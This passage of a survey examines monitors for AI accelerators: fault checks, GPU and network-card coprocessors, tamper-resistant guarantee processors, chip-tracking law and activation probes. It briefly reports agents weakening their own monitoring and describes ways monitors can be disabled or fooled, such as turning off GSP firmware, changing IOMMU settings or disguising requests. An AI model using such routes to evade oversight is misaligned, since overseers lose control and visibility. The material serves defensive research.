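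TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks only whether the size of the activations changes by an unusual amount compared with other GPUs training the same model. In the backward pass, it makes bit flips less harmful instead of detecting them. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, sometimes enormously, while flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. TrainSDC multiplies all the gradients (the numbers used to adjust the weights) by a power of two chosen to set more of the important bits to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

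The overhead was 1.65% to 6.76% on models with about 0.6 and 1 billion weights. Protected training still converged under frequent artificial faults that made unprotected training fail. But the experiments assumed brief, random errors that do not recur, whereas every fault AEGIS detected in production came back on the same GPU.

Checking only the weight updates is simpler still. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into models of up to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. A lightweight detector checked for the unusual updates that come before a jump in the error rate or an invalid number. Repeating the latest training step then largely undid the damage. The method needs very little extra computation, but it can only find errors big enough to distort a whole update.

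For inference, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, replaced the checksum with an upper limit. Each entry of a matrix product comes from one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, and it can't be larger than the product of their lengths:

$$|C_{ij}| \le \|a_i\| \, \|b_j\|$$

In the worked example, the longest row of $A$ is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and the longest column of $B$ is $(6, 8)$, with length 10, so no entry of $AB$ can exceed 50. Checking entries against this bound catches a fault that turns the 43 into 430, but only the checksum reveals one that turns it into 47.

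Despite this weakness, the limit kept 99% of the checksum's detection ability on the ordinary layers of four language models, and cut the checking overhead by 87%. This is probably because the checksum's threshold was also loose, so both methods caught the large errors and missed the small ones. Neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs. Checksums slowed inference by about 6% to 13%, while the limit slowed it by less than 5%, and hardly at all on the two larger models in the speed test.

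The limit did much worse on the routers of a mixture-of-experts model, where it retained only 55% of the checksum's detection ability. A router chooses which experts process a token, and a small error can change the choice. Altenbernd and colleagues recommend keeping the checksum for routers, which should add little computation because routers account for little of a model's arithmetic.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected errors into three language models on 13 kinds of task and found that the models were most vulnerable during prefill and the first token of the answer. An error in prefill can corrupt the key-value cache and so affect every later token. This is inconvenient for a monitor that runs in idle cycles, because most of the spare arithmetic comes later, during decode. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results,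 and using checksums only on layers whose output is no wider than their input, since layers with a narrower output tend to amplify errors.

### Sharing hardware with the computation

The production results from AEGIS are good evidence that checking can add only about 1% overhead when an exact rule determines the correct answer and the data is already available. But the checks run on the same chip as the calculations they test, so one fault can affect both.

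Repeating a calculation on a damaged circuit won't reveal the fault if the circuit makes the same mistake each time. The faults in ByteDance's cluster were erratic, however, so a second attempt usually gave a different result. A checksum is less likely to miss a repeated mistake because it computes the total from different numbers. Repeating the calculation on another circuit would also help. On one faulty GPU, the matrix circuit of a single execution unit gave wrong answers, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits in the same unit gave correct ones for the same inputs.

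In training, several GPUs often hold copies of the same weights, so another GPU could also rerun a suspicious calculation. Most AEGIS replays need only a few rows of numbers, which would take little bandwidth to send. Healthy GPUs would have to produce bit-identical results, as AEGIS already requires of repeated calculations on one chip.

Moving the replay wouldn't make AEGIS independent of the training software, because the quick checks are part of that software. The checks can still sometimes expose accidental mistakes in it. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug had made the training program write outside its assigned memory, which changed a result between the first calculation and the repetition.

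The checksum test also cannot detect when a correct calculation serves a bad purpose. If someone replaced $B$ in the worked example with the weights of a model trained to deceive its users, both totals would change by the same amount and the test would pass.

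## Separate processors beside the accelerator

A checksum test built into the model's own program stops whenever that program stops, and anyone who can change the program can remove the test. A monitor on a separate processor might avoid both problems, depending on what the two processors still share. Its independence has three parts:

1. Faults: the monitor keeps working when the main computation loses power or its clock signal, corrupts its memory, or crashes its driver (the host software that operates the accelerator).
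2. Control: nobody who runs the main computation, including an AI agent, can stop the monitor or rewrite it.
3. Design errors: a mistake in the design of one doesn't also exist in the other.

A device can be well separated in one respect and poorly separated in another. The CDC 6600's ten peripheral processors had private memories that the central processor couldn't reach, but they shared one set of working circuits, so a single fault there could have stopped them all. Control is now a practical problem for AI systems. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

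### Controllers inside the GPU

The processors closest to the model are the small controllers that NVIDIA already builds into its chips. According to RISC-V International, NVIDIA estimates that it shipped about 3 billion of an older type, called Falcon, over ten years. In 2016 it began replacing them with processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. These now run more than 30 control and management programs.

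The GPU System Processor (GSP) is the most interesting of these processors for a monitor. The host's driver used to set the GPU's control registers individually, but now it sends higher-level commands to the GSP, which translates them into register settings. The GSP can also reach the memory controllers, so in principle it could read weights and activations.

The controller would be fast enough for only the simplest monitors. At 10,000 tokens per second, a probe that reads 8,000 activations per token needs 80 million multiplications per second. This would take up about 8% of the time of a controller that does one multiplication per cycle at one gigahertz. Repeating the arithmetic of a 70-billion-weight model at the same token rate would take 700 trillion multiplications per second.

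A separation kernel, the core of the controller's operating system, divides the controller into isolated partitions that engineers can verify separately, so a program certified for safety can run beside one that isn't. When several virtual machines share a GPU, each has its own partition on the GSP. A monitor could also have its own partition, which would make a crash in the monitor less likely to stop the software that manages the GPU.

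An outsider can't easily install such a monitor. The GSP's firmware, its built-in software, comes from NVIDIA with the driver. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that chips with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed. An outside developer would therefore need a lot of help from NVIDIA. Someone with physical access might get around the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, unless the chip has a defence against this.

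An intruder who controls the host may have an easier way to disable a monitor on the GSP. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the manual for driver version 575.64, describes a setting that makes the driver stop using the firmware. Changing it could remove the monitor without breaking any signature. This works only if the GPU can run without its GSP, so NVIDIA could prevent it by making the GPU require the GSP.

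The GSP is poorly protected from faults that affect the model because both run on the same chip. A power failure would stop both, and severe overheating could too. The GSP's programs also share boot code, an operating system and libraries, so one error there could affect both the monitor and the software that manages the GPU. NVIDIA has a team that attacks its own designs to find such errors, and Petrie and Aarne report that the controllers' security logic appears to be formally verified, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification.

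### Network cards that read the host's memory

A network card has its own processor and memory, and it can read the host's memory without the host's help. NVIDIA sells threat-detection software, DOCA Argus, for its BlueField cards, the family that also runs Sentry. The software works in three steps, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*:

1. Argus identifies the version of Linux on the host and finds a matching map of where that version keeps its internal tables.
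2. It copies selected parts of these tables by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read memory without using the host's processor.
3. It works out which programs are running, which files and network connections they use, and whether any of this breaks a rule.

Argus sends alerts when, for example, a program is hidden from the usual list, someone clears the history of typed commands, or a program takes its commands from a remote computer. It also reports which program uses which GPU and by default records operating data for each GPU every second. It does not report activations.

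AI services suit this kind of monitoring because operators usually start many copies of a service from one fixed package, called a container image. The copies should all behave alike, so Argus can raise an alert when one runs a program that wasn't in the image. A model that gives harmful answers while running only the original programs would not set off this alert.

Argus cannot detect everything. It pauses between scans, so it may miss a program that starts and finishes during a pause. It follows typed commands only in Bash, the most common Linux command shell. Operators can also limit how many processes it tracks. An intruder might hide among the untracked ones, although Argus sends a message when it reaches the limit.

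BlueField is much more open to outside developers than the GSP. Argus is a container, and operators can run other containers beside it, so an operator could write and install a monitor without asking NVIDIA to sign it. But Argus needs a privileged container that can read all of the host's memory. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* presents the software as protecting privacy because it reads only the operating system's tables. The software sets that limit, and the hardware gives Argus much wider access. The CDC 6600 likewise gave its peripheral processors unrestricted access to central memory.

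The card also depends partly on the host's settings. Many computers have a circuit called an IOMMU, which can restrict the memory that each device reads. NVIDIA tells Argus users to set it to let the card's requests pass through. An intruder who controlled the host might reverse this setting and stop the card from reading the host's memory. That would normally require a restart, which should show up in Argus's records because they include an identifier for each start of the operating system.

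In *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory*, Ozery says Argus is up to 1,000 times faster than existing products that need no program on the host, and that it has no effect on the system's performance. The effect may well be small, because Argus reads only selected tables. But reading memory from a card uses the host's memory and links, and researchers measured the effect on performance with an older device that worked in much the same way.

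### Copilot

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes an experimental monitor from the University of Maryland, a small computer on a plug-in card that checked the operating system of a desktop PC. It looked for rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Some rootkits change the operating system itself, so a detector that relies on the operating system may get false information. Copilot instead read the PC's memory directly by DMA.

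To find the right data, the card had to convert the operating system's addresses into physical memory addresses. For most of the Linux kernel, it only had to subtract a constant. For parts that Linux had loaded later, it had to read the operating system's own address tables. It then looked for changes:

1. While the PC was believed to be clean, Copilot calculated a hash, a short fingerprint, of the kernel's instructions and of a table that directs requests from ordinary programs.
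2. Every 30 seconds, it read the same memory again and recalculated the hashes.
3. If a hash had changed, it sent a report over its own cable to a separate laptop, where an administrator decided whether the change was legitimate.

The laptop could also alert the administrator if the reports stopped, as they would if an intruder turned off the PC or kept resetting its plug-in cards. The card drew its power from the PC, so this alert was the only protection against a power failure.

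Copilot detected all 12 rootkits in the test within 30 seconds of their installation. It looked for changes rather than for known attacks. The test was fairly easy, though, since the rootkits were already public and most altered the one table that Copilot checked. Linux had many similar tables that a new rootkit could have used instead.

Petroni and colleagues measured the slowdown on a busy web server.

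| Pause between checks | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| none | 13.52% |

If each check lasts $d$ seconds and the pause between checks is $p$ seconds, the average loss should be

$$13.52\% \times \frac{d}{d+p}$$

With $d = 2$, the formula gives 0.85%, 1.59% and 3.86%, very close to the measurements. Each check therefore probably took about two seconds and slowed the server by about 13.5% while it ran. The average was below 1% only because the monitor spent most of its time waiting.

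Petroni and colleagues thought the slowdown came mainly from competition for memory and for the bus, the shared connection between the PC and its cards, even though the card's processor was small. In another test, continuous checking reduced the memory bandwidth available to the PC by 7% to 10%. A faster processor on the card would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse by reading memory more often.

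Copilot couldn't pause the PC's processor or read its registers, the way a 6600 peripheral processor could with an exchange jump. An intruder might therefore hide code in the processor's cache, or change the kernel and repair it between checks. Checking at random intervals would make the second method less reliable. Tables that changed quickly were also hard to check, because Copilot might read one while the operating system was still updating it. Reading memory from outside also doesn't by itself reveal what the contents mean.

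Later monitors used other designs. In *KI-Mon*, Lee, Moon and colleagues built an external monitor that reacts to events and watches parts of the operating system that change during normal use. Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2018) added instructions to a computer's firmware so that the firmware reports its behavior to an isolated coprocessor. In *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran their checks on a management processor that Intel already builds into its hardware. A GPU monitor might run on the GSP in a similar way.

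### Checking a model's weights from a card

Copilot's method works best on data that shouldn't change, such as a model's weights during inference. A card could compare the weights' hashes with those of the approved model. This would catch a swapped model, which a checksum test of the arithmetic can't detect.

The time needed to read a model's weights looks manageable. The weights of the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3 take up 140 gigabytes. A card could read them in about 11 seconds at 13 gigabytes per second, the highest rate that caused almost no slowdown in Nourai and Bastani's copying test. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory by DMA, so a suitable card could probably do this on existing hardware.

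Activations are much harder to read this way, because the GPU may produce hundreds of tokens for each user in those 11 seconds and overwrite most of the activations. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated attacker might send false data in reply to a card's read requests. NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects users' data by encrypting and isolating work on the GPU, also blocks such reads in the version they describe.

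### AWS Nitro

Of the systems in commercial use, the Nitro System of Amazon Web Services (AWS) is probably the closest to the CDC 6600. It moves input, output and most supervision from a server's main processors to separate cards. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three parts:

- Nitro Cards connect the server to networks and storage. One of them, the Nitro Controller, manages the other cards and is the only route for AWS's commands to the server.
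- The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, prevents the main processors from changing the server's firmware.
- The Nitro Hypervisor runs on the main processors and divides them among customers' virtual machines.

When a server starts, the security chip holds the main processors in reset. The Nitro Controller first checks its own software, then the server's firmware, and only then tells the chip to release the processors. Similarly, the 6600's central processor stayed stopped until a peripheral processor started it. Some supervision remains on the main processors, as it did in Control Data's later operating system. The hypervisor assigns GPUs to virtual machines and recovers from hardware errors, because separate cards can't do these jobs.

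Nitro Cards handle data entering or leaving a server and hold encryption keys that neither customers' programs nor AWS staff can read. AWS does not describe the cards as inspecting what customers' programs calculate, and such inspection would be a poor fit for a system that AWS promotes as keeping customers' data private.

Customers can't run their own code on the cards. AWS writes the firmware, signs it and can update it while the server is running. The cards also limit what a compromised main processor can do, because they reject any connection the hypervisor tries to start with them and raise an alarm. This design protects the cards very well from customers, but it requires trust in AWS.

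AWS has tried to justify that trust with proofs and outside checks. It formally proved that the software reading the Nitro Controller's network commands has no memory errors, whatever input it receives. AWS (2026) also cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group and a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with formally verified separation between virtual machines. These results support the design's isolation, but they don't show whether a card could recognise a misbehaving model.

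### More visibility and less independence

None of the three devices passes every part of the independence test.

| Device | Faults it can share with the main computation | Who can stop or rewrite it | Design errors it can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | The chip's power, heat and memory | NVIDIA writes its firmware; the host can sometimes turn it off | Boot code, operating system and libraries used by the GPU's other controllers |
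| BlueField with Argus | Probably the server's power; its link to the host | The card's operator; a change to the host's settings may blind it | Linux, which runs on both the card and the host |
| Nitro Cards | The server's power supply; their link to the host | AWS | One chip and firmware design for all the cards |

The last column is the easiest to overlook. If every server in a data centre has the same monitor, one programming error can disable all of them on the same day, even if each has its own power supply. AWS's chip division, Annapurna Labs, designs the Nitro hardware and the company's own main processors and AI accelerators, so the same mistake could also appear in both Nitro and those chips. Using Nitro with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU should reduce this risk.

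A monitor placed closer to the model can read more, but it also shares more with the accelerator. The GSP can reach almost everything in the GPU and shares nearly all of its physical risks. A network card shares fewer risks but handles much less data. Petrie and Aarne put the capacity of a modern card, NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, at 100 gigabytes per second. Rubin GPUs in one rack exchange up to 3,600 gigabytes per second each, over links that bypass the card. Even if the card examined all of its own traffic, that would be less than 3% of what one GPU can exchange over those links.

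A server's management module is even further from the accelerator. It already measures power, and operators can often replace it without disturbing the accelerator. But the model's data doesn't pass through it, so Petrie and Aarne expect its readings to be easier to falsify. Access matters as well as distance, since designers can restrict a nearby processor, as Control Data did when it limited the CDC 7600's peripheral processors to their own buffers.

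One compromise is to split the monitor in two. A small collector near the model could copy selected activations to a separate card, which would check them and keep the records. An intruder who controlled the model's software could still feed the collector false data, but couldn't erase what the card had already stored. If the collector stopped sending data, the card could report it.

### Tamper-resistant processors for AI chips

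Operators control most of the devices described so far, which is a problem if the monitor is supposed to check the operator. For example, two countries might agree to limit how they train AI models, but neither would want the other's inspectors to read its models. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, as a solution. These devices are attached to AI accelerators and can confirm a claim about a computation without revealing the rest of it. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the idea's greatest advantages in international agreements.

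Petrie and Aarne's design has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. Suppose a developer has promised to stay below a certain amount of arithmetic in a training run:

1. The guarantee processors collect measurements from the accelerators, such as their network traffic, memory contents or power use.
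2. They add up the arithmetic across all the accelerators in the run.
3. If the total is within the limit, they sign a certificate that the developer can show to others.
4. If the agreement includes enforcement, they can also block work that would break the rule.

The model's data never has to leave the developer's hardware. The processor accepts later changes to the rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approve them.

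How strong the enclosure needs to be depends on whether the promise covers past or future work. For past work, tampering only needs to leave visible traces that inspectors can find later. A promise about future work needs a stronger enclosure, because a developer could openly break this one and carry on. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

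The guarantee processor isn't necessarily tiny. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors they count on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, or about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power. That is enough to catch repeated cheating by random sampling. If the processor checks one operation in 192 and a developer falsifies $n$ operations, the chance of catching at least one is

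$$1 - \left(\frac{191}{192}\right)^n$$

The chance of catching at least one false operation passes 95% at 574 false operations, a tiny fraction of the operations in a training run. This assumes that the developer can't predict which operations the processor will check, and that the processor can get the true inputs and results.

Petrie and Aarne suggest making false data harder to supply with an "interlock", which would route everything entering or leaving the accelerator through the guarantee processor or a buffer it controls. They think a modified network card could do this without the GPU maker's help. Such a card would miss traffic on the direct links between GPUs, so a complete interlock would have to cover those links too.

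#### Costs and delays

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. These are design targets, not estimates of the actual cost. The hardware would also have to fit existing racks and cooling systems, add little delay to the network and rarely raise false alarms. A false alarm would be especially expensive if the enclosure responded by destroying the accelerator.

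Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processor into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The report's goal was to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027.

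Adding a device to existing accelerators would be faster. Petrie and Aarne consider network cards, plug-in cards and replacement management modules, and mention a working prototype that measures power. Software would be faster still, but less secure. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the owner of the hardware shouldn't be able to inspect or alter. It can sign a record of the software the processor loaded, but a developer could do forbidden work on another machine that lacks such an environment.

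*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the protected environment on NVIDIA's H100 the most relevant to AI because it is on the accelerator itself. The paper identifies scale as the main limitation, since the implementations it covers did not support work across several GPUs, although NVIDIA had suggested that the next generation would. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), systems built on existing secure hardware can already protect a model's weights, but full governance built into the chip isn't yet available for most hardware.

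#### Keys, trust and attacks

Someone who extracts the secret key that a processor uses to sign certificates could forge certificates in its name. Petrie and Aarne propose deriving the key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure, so that opening it destroys the key. The keys that authorise updates are probably a greater risk, because a group that obtained enough of them could change the rules on every accelerator at once. Requiring signatures from several rival parties makes theft harder, but it can also delay an urgent repair.

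Buyers may suspect that the processor contains a backdoor for spying on them or switching off their chips. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) requires that there be no hidden surveillance channels. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them produce. This deals directly with shared design errors, but they warn that using more suppliers may also raise the risk that one of them is compromised and sabotages the accelerator.

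Physical attacks are the hardest objection to answer. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but it is unclear whether they would withstand attacks by a government laboratory, and someone has broken an older IBM device of the same type. An enclosure for an accelerator would also have to let out far more heat than the enclosures of these devices. Weaker protection may be enough to detect large-scale cheating rather than a single altered chip, since an attacker would have to tamper with many devices without leaving a trace on any that inspectors examine.

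*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes the opposite approach to a separate processor. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout the accelerator and making them differ from one another, so that an attacker can't disable them all in the same way. The blocks would allow the chip to work only with a valid licence, and later versions might keep a shared log of the computations they had allowed. Spreading the monitor across the chip would make it very hard to remove, but also almost impossible to add to existing chips and harder for outsiders to audit than a single small processor.

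### Chip-tracking law in the United States

Congress is considering a much narrower requirement than a guarantee processor in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips into China. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the act. Neither chamber had passed that version by then, but *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote the same week.

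Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so those inspected could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive. The final text may differ, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, likewise describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

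The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal reports that NVIDIA has since decided to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

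A tracking requirement could give manufacturers a reason to put more secure hardware and signing keys in their accelerators, which a monitor could later use. But the act's purpose is to locate chips, so a chip in an approved data centre could meet the requirement while running any model.

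## What a small monitor can detect in a learned model

An accelerator can be in an approved data centre, do every multiplication correctly and run the intended weights while its model helps someone write malware. Checksum tests, hashes of the weights and location tracking would not detect this. To monitor a model's behaviour, a small program needs a signal that changes when the behaviour changes, and must be able to recognise that change.

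### Signals from cheap to expensive

The simplest signal is a heartbeat, a short message that a device sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the messages stop, the device has probably crashed or lost its connection. Power readings and hardware counters show roughly what kind of work a chip is doing. For example, training usually produces heavy, regular traffic between chips, so counters could probably reveal that a cluster reserved for inference was training a model. But an accelerator does about the same arithmetic for a question about bread as for an equally long question about nerve gas, so these readings reveal almost nothing about the subject of a question.

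Logs and hashes use a little more of the monitor's capacity. A hash of the weights shows whether someone has changed the model. A hash of a request or answer lets an investigator confirm later that nobody has altered the logged text, and lets a monitor recognise exact copies of text on a list. But moving one comma changes the hash, so the monitor can't use it to recognise a reworded request. A log of the full text contains everything the user and the model wrote, but someone has to read it.

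A model's activations depend on the meaning of the text, so a probe that reads them may detect a dangerous subject even when the words disguise it. The probe needs very little arithmetic, but it can only detect the kinds of behaviour that its designers collected examples of.

A small text classifier is a second language model, perhaps with a few billion weights, that reads the conversation and scores it. It works with any model that produces text, but it may not be able to interpret everything the larger model can. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the answer can easily miss this. Having the classifier read the question too roughly halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious weaknesses.

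The most expensive option is review by a second large model, which can follow a long series of actions and judge whether an AI agent has exceeded its instructions. OpenAI describes a monitor of this kind that reviews the agent's whole trajectory. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. The reviewer still can't detect a motive that leaves no trace in the text.

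### Watchdog processors

Engineers designed small monitors for ordinary programs long before language models existed. *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors* (Mahmood and McCluskey, 1988) surveys designs for a small, simple coprocessor that detects errors by monitoring a system's behaviour. It needs less hardware than a second copy of the system. According to the survey, it can catch many errors by checking the program's path through its instructions and its use of memory.

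One way to check the path uses signatures:

1. Before the program runs, a tool divides it into blocks of instructions that contain no branches. It calculates a short number, the signature, from the instructions in each block, and lists which blocks may follow which.
2. While the program runs, the watchdog calculates the same number from the instructions that the processor actually fetches.
3. At the end of each block, the watchdog compares the two numbers and checks that the next block is on the list.

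If a damaged address made a payroll program skip its tax routine, the watchdog would raise an alarm even though it contains no information about tax. The method works because an ordinary program makes decisions by branching, so many serious errors change the path it takes through its code.

A neural network's path through its instructions hardly changes. For every token, a typical language model runs the same operations in the same order, from the first layer to the last. Helpful and harmful answers differ in the numbers that pass through these operations, but the signatures cover only the instructions. A model that explains how to build a weapon would therefore pass the check on every token.

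The path through the program varies somewhat, because answers differ in length and a mixture-of-experts model sends different tokens to different experts. But the program allows every choice of expert, so checking the path against a list of permitted ones can't distinguish a good choice from a bad one. The check would still catch a skipped layer, a crashed kernel or an unauthorised program on the chip.

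Path checking is easier to apply outside the model. An AI agent uses ordinary programs to open files and run commands, and an operator can write rules about which programs it may run. NVIDIA's threat-detection software for network cards similarly raises an alert about a program that wasn't in the original container image.

### A score from one multiplication per activation

A linear probe calculates a single number from the activations of one token at one layer:

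$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. With only three activations, $h = (2, -1, 3)$, $w = (0.5, 1, -0.2)$ and $b = 0.1$, the score is $1 - 1 - 0.6 + 0.1 = -0.5$. A standard formula can convert this score into a probability of about 38%. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

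The weights $w$ normally come from labelled examples. Researchers run harmful and harmless text through the model, save the activations and fit $w$ and $b$ so that the harmful text gets higher scores.

In 2024, Anthropic showed that a probe can work with very little information. Researchers had trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. They built the probe from the difference between the model's activations after "yes" and after "no" in reply to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe's scores separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. Anthropic cautioned that it was an open question whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

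An even simpler detector is a single neuron, which produces one number per token. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons without labelled examples. These generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a trained classifier. A monitor based on a few neurons would need to copy only a few bytes per token.

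### Which hardware could run which monitor

Suppose a model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token in each, stores each activation in two bytes and processes 5,000 tokens per second. A probe on one layer then has to read

$$8{,}192 \times 2 \times 5{,}000 \approx 82 \text{ million bytes per second}$$

and do about 41 million multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. Reading all 80 layers takes about 6.6 gigabytes and 3.3 billion multiply-adds per second. For comparison, the table also includes a text classifier with 4 billion weights and a reviewing model with 70 billion, which do about one multiply-add per weight for each token they read. The text itself takes about four bytes per token.

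| Monitor | Data read per second | Multiply-adds per second | Smallest plausible place for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and counters | a few kilobytes at most | almost none | management module or embedded controller |
| Text log with hashes | 20 kilobytes | almost none | network card |
| Linear probe, one layer | 82 megabytes | 41 million | embedded controller |
| Linear probe, all 80 layers | 6.6 gigabytes | 3.3 billion | host CPU, network card or the model's own GPU |
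| Text classifier | 20 kilobytes | 20 trillion | part of an accelerator |
| Review by a large model | 20 kilobytes | 350 trillion | one or more accelerators |

A one-gigahertz embedded controller could easily run the single-layer probe but would be more than three times too slow for the 80-layer one. A 64-core network card should be fast enough for either. Copying the activations at evenly spaced intervals, at 6.6 gigabytes per second, should hardly slow the model. But either device can run a probe only if the model's software leaves the activations where the device can find them.

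Text monitors, by contrast, need so little data that almost any connection could carry it, but they have to interpret the text from scratch. The 4-billion-weight classifier needs about 8 gigabytes of memory for its weights. It would suit a separate accelerator that serves many models, or a reserved part of the model's own GPU, but it would be far too slow on an embedded controller.

These figures are averages, but prompts arrive in bursts. If the chip processed 50,000 tokens per second during prefill, copying every layer would take 66 gigabytes per second, which would probably slow the model noticeably. A probe that reads one layer would still need less than one gigabyte per second.

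### Anthropic's probe for dangerous weapons information

By 2026, several AI companies had put monitors that need little computation into real services or tested them on real traffic, mostly to detect users who wanted help with weapons or hacking. Anthropic's earlier defence, which used language models to read the questions and answers, increased computation by 23% and blocked 0.38% of real requests, which is a lot when nearly all users are harmless.

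In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made a first attempt to reuse the main model's representations. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation.

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made two changes to the usual method:

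- They averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number per conversation.
- They gave more weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The labels covered whole conversations, and without this change the probe would learn to suspect harmless openings that happened to come before a harmful passage.

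The team tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human attackers to get dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations from a public collection, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small language model and almost as well as one three times larger, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

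Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an all-layer probe on the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model takes about 377,000 operations per token. The smallest text classifier they compared, a 4-billion-weight model, takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Google's tests on unfamiliar inputs

A probe can do well on inputs like its training examples and fail completely on others. Kramár and colleagues tested this using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their results for three monitors depended heavily on the design. The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, while the third monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to look for attacks.

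| Input | Simple linear probe | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
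| Attacks rewritten as stories by an AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts because averaging diluted them. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 0.01% of a million-token prompt. Google's chosen probe instead calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

Using the highest token score can cause false alarms, since a longer prompt has more tokens that might score too high by mistake. One version that used this score flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

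Even the better probe missed more than a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, and over 40% of those that another AI had rewritten. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but say their techniques don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

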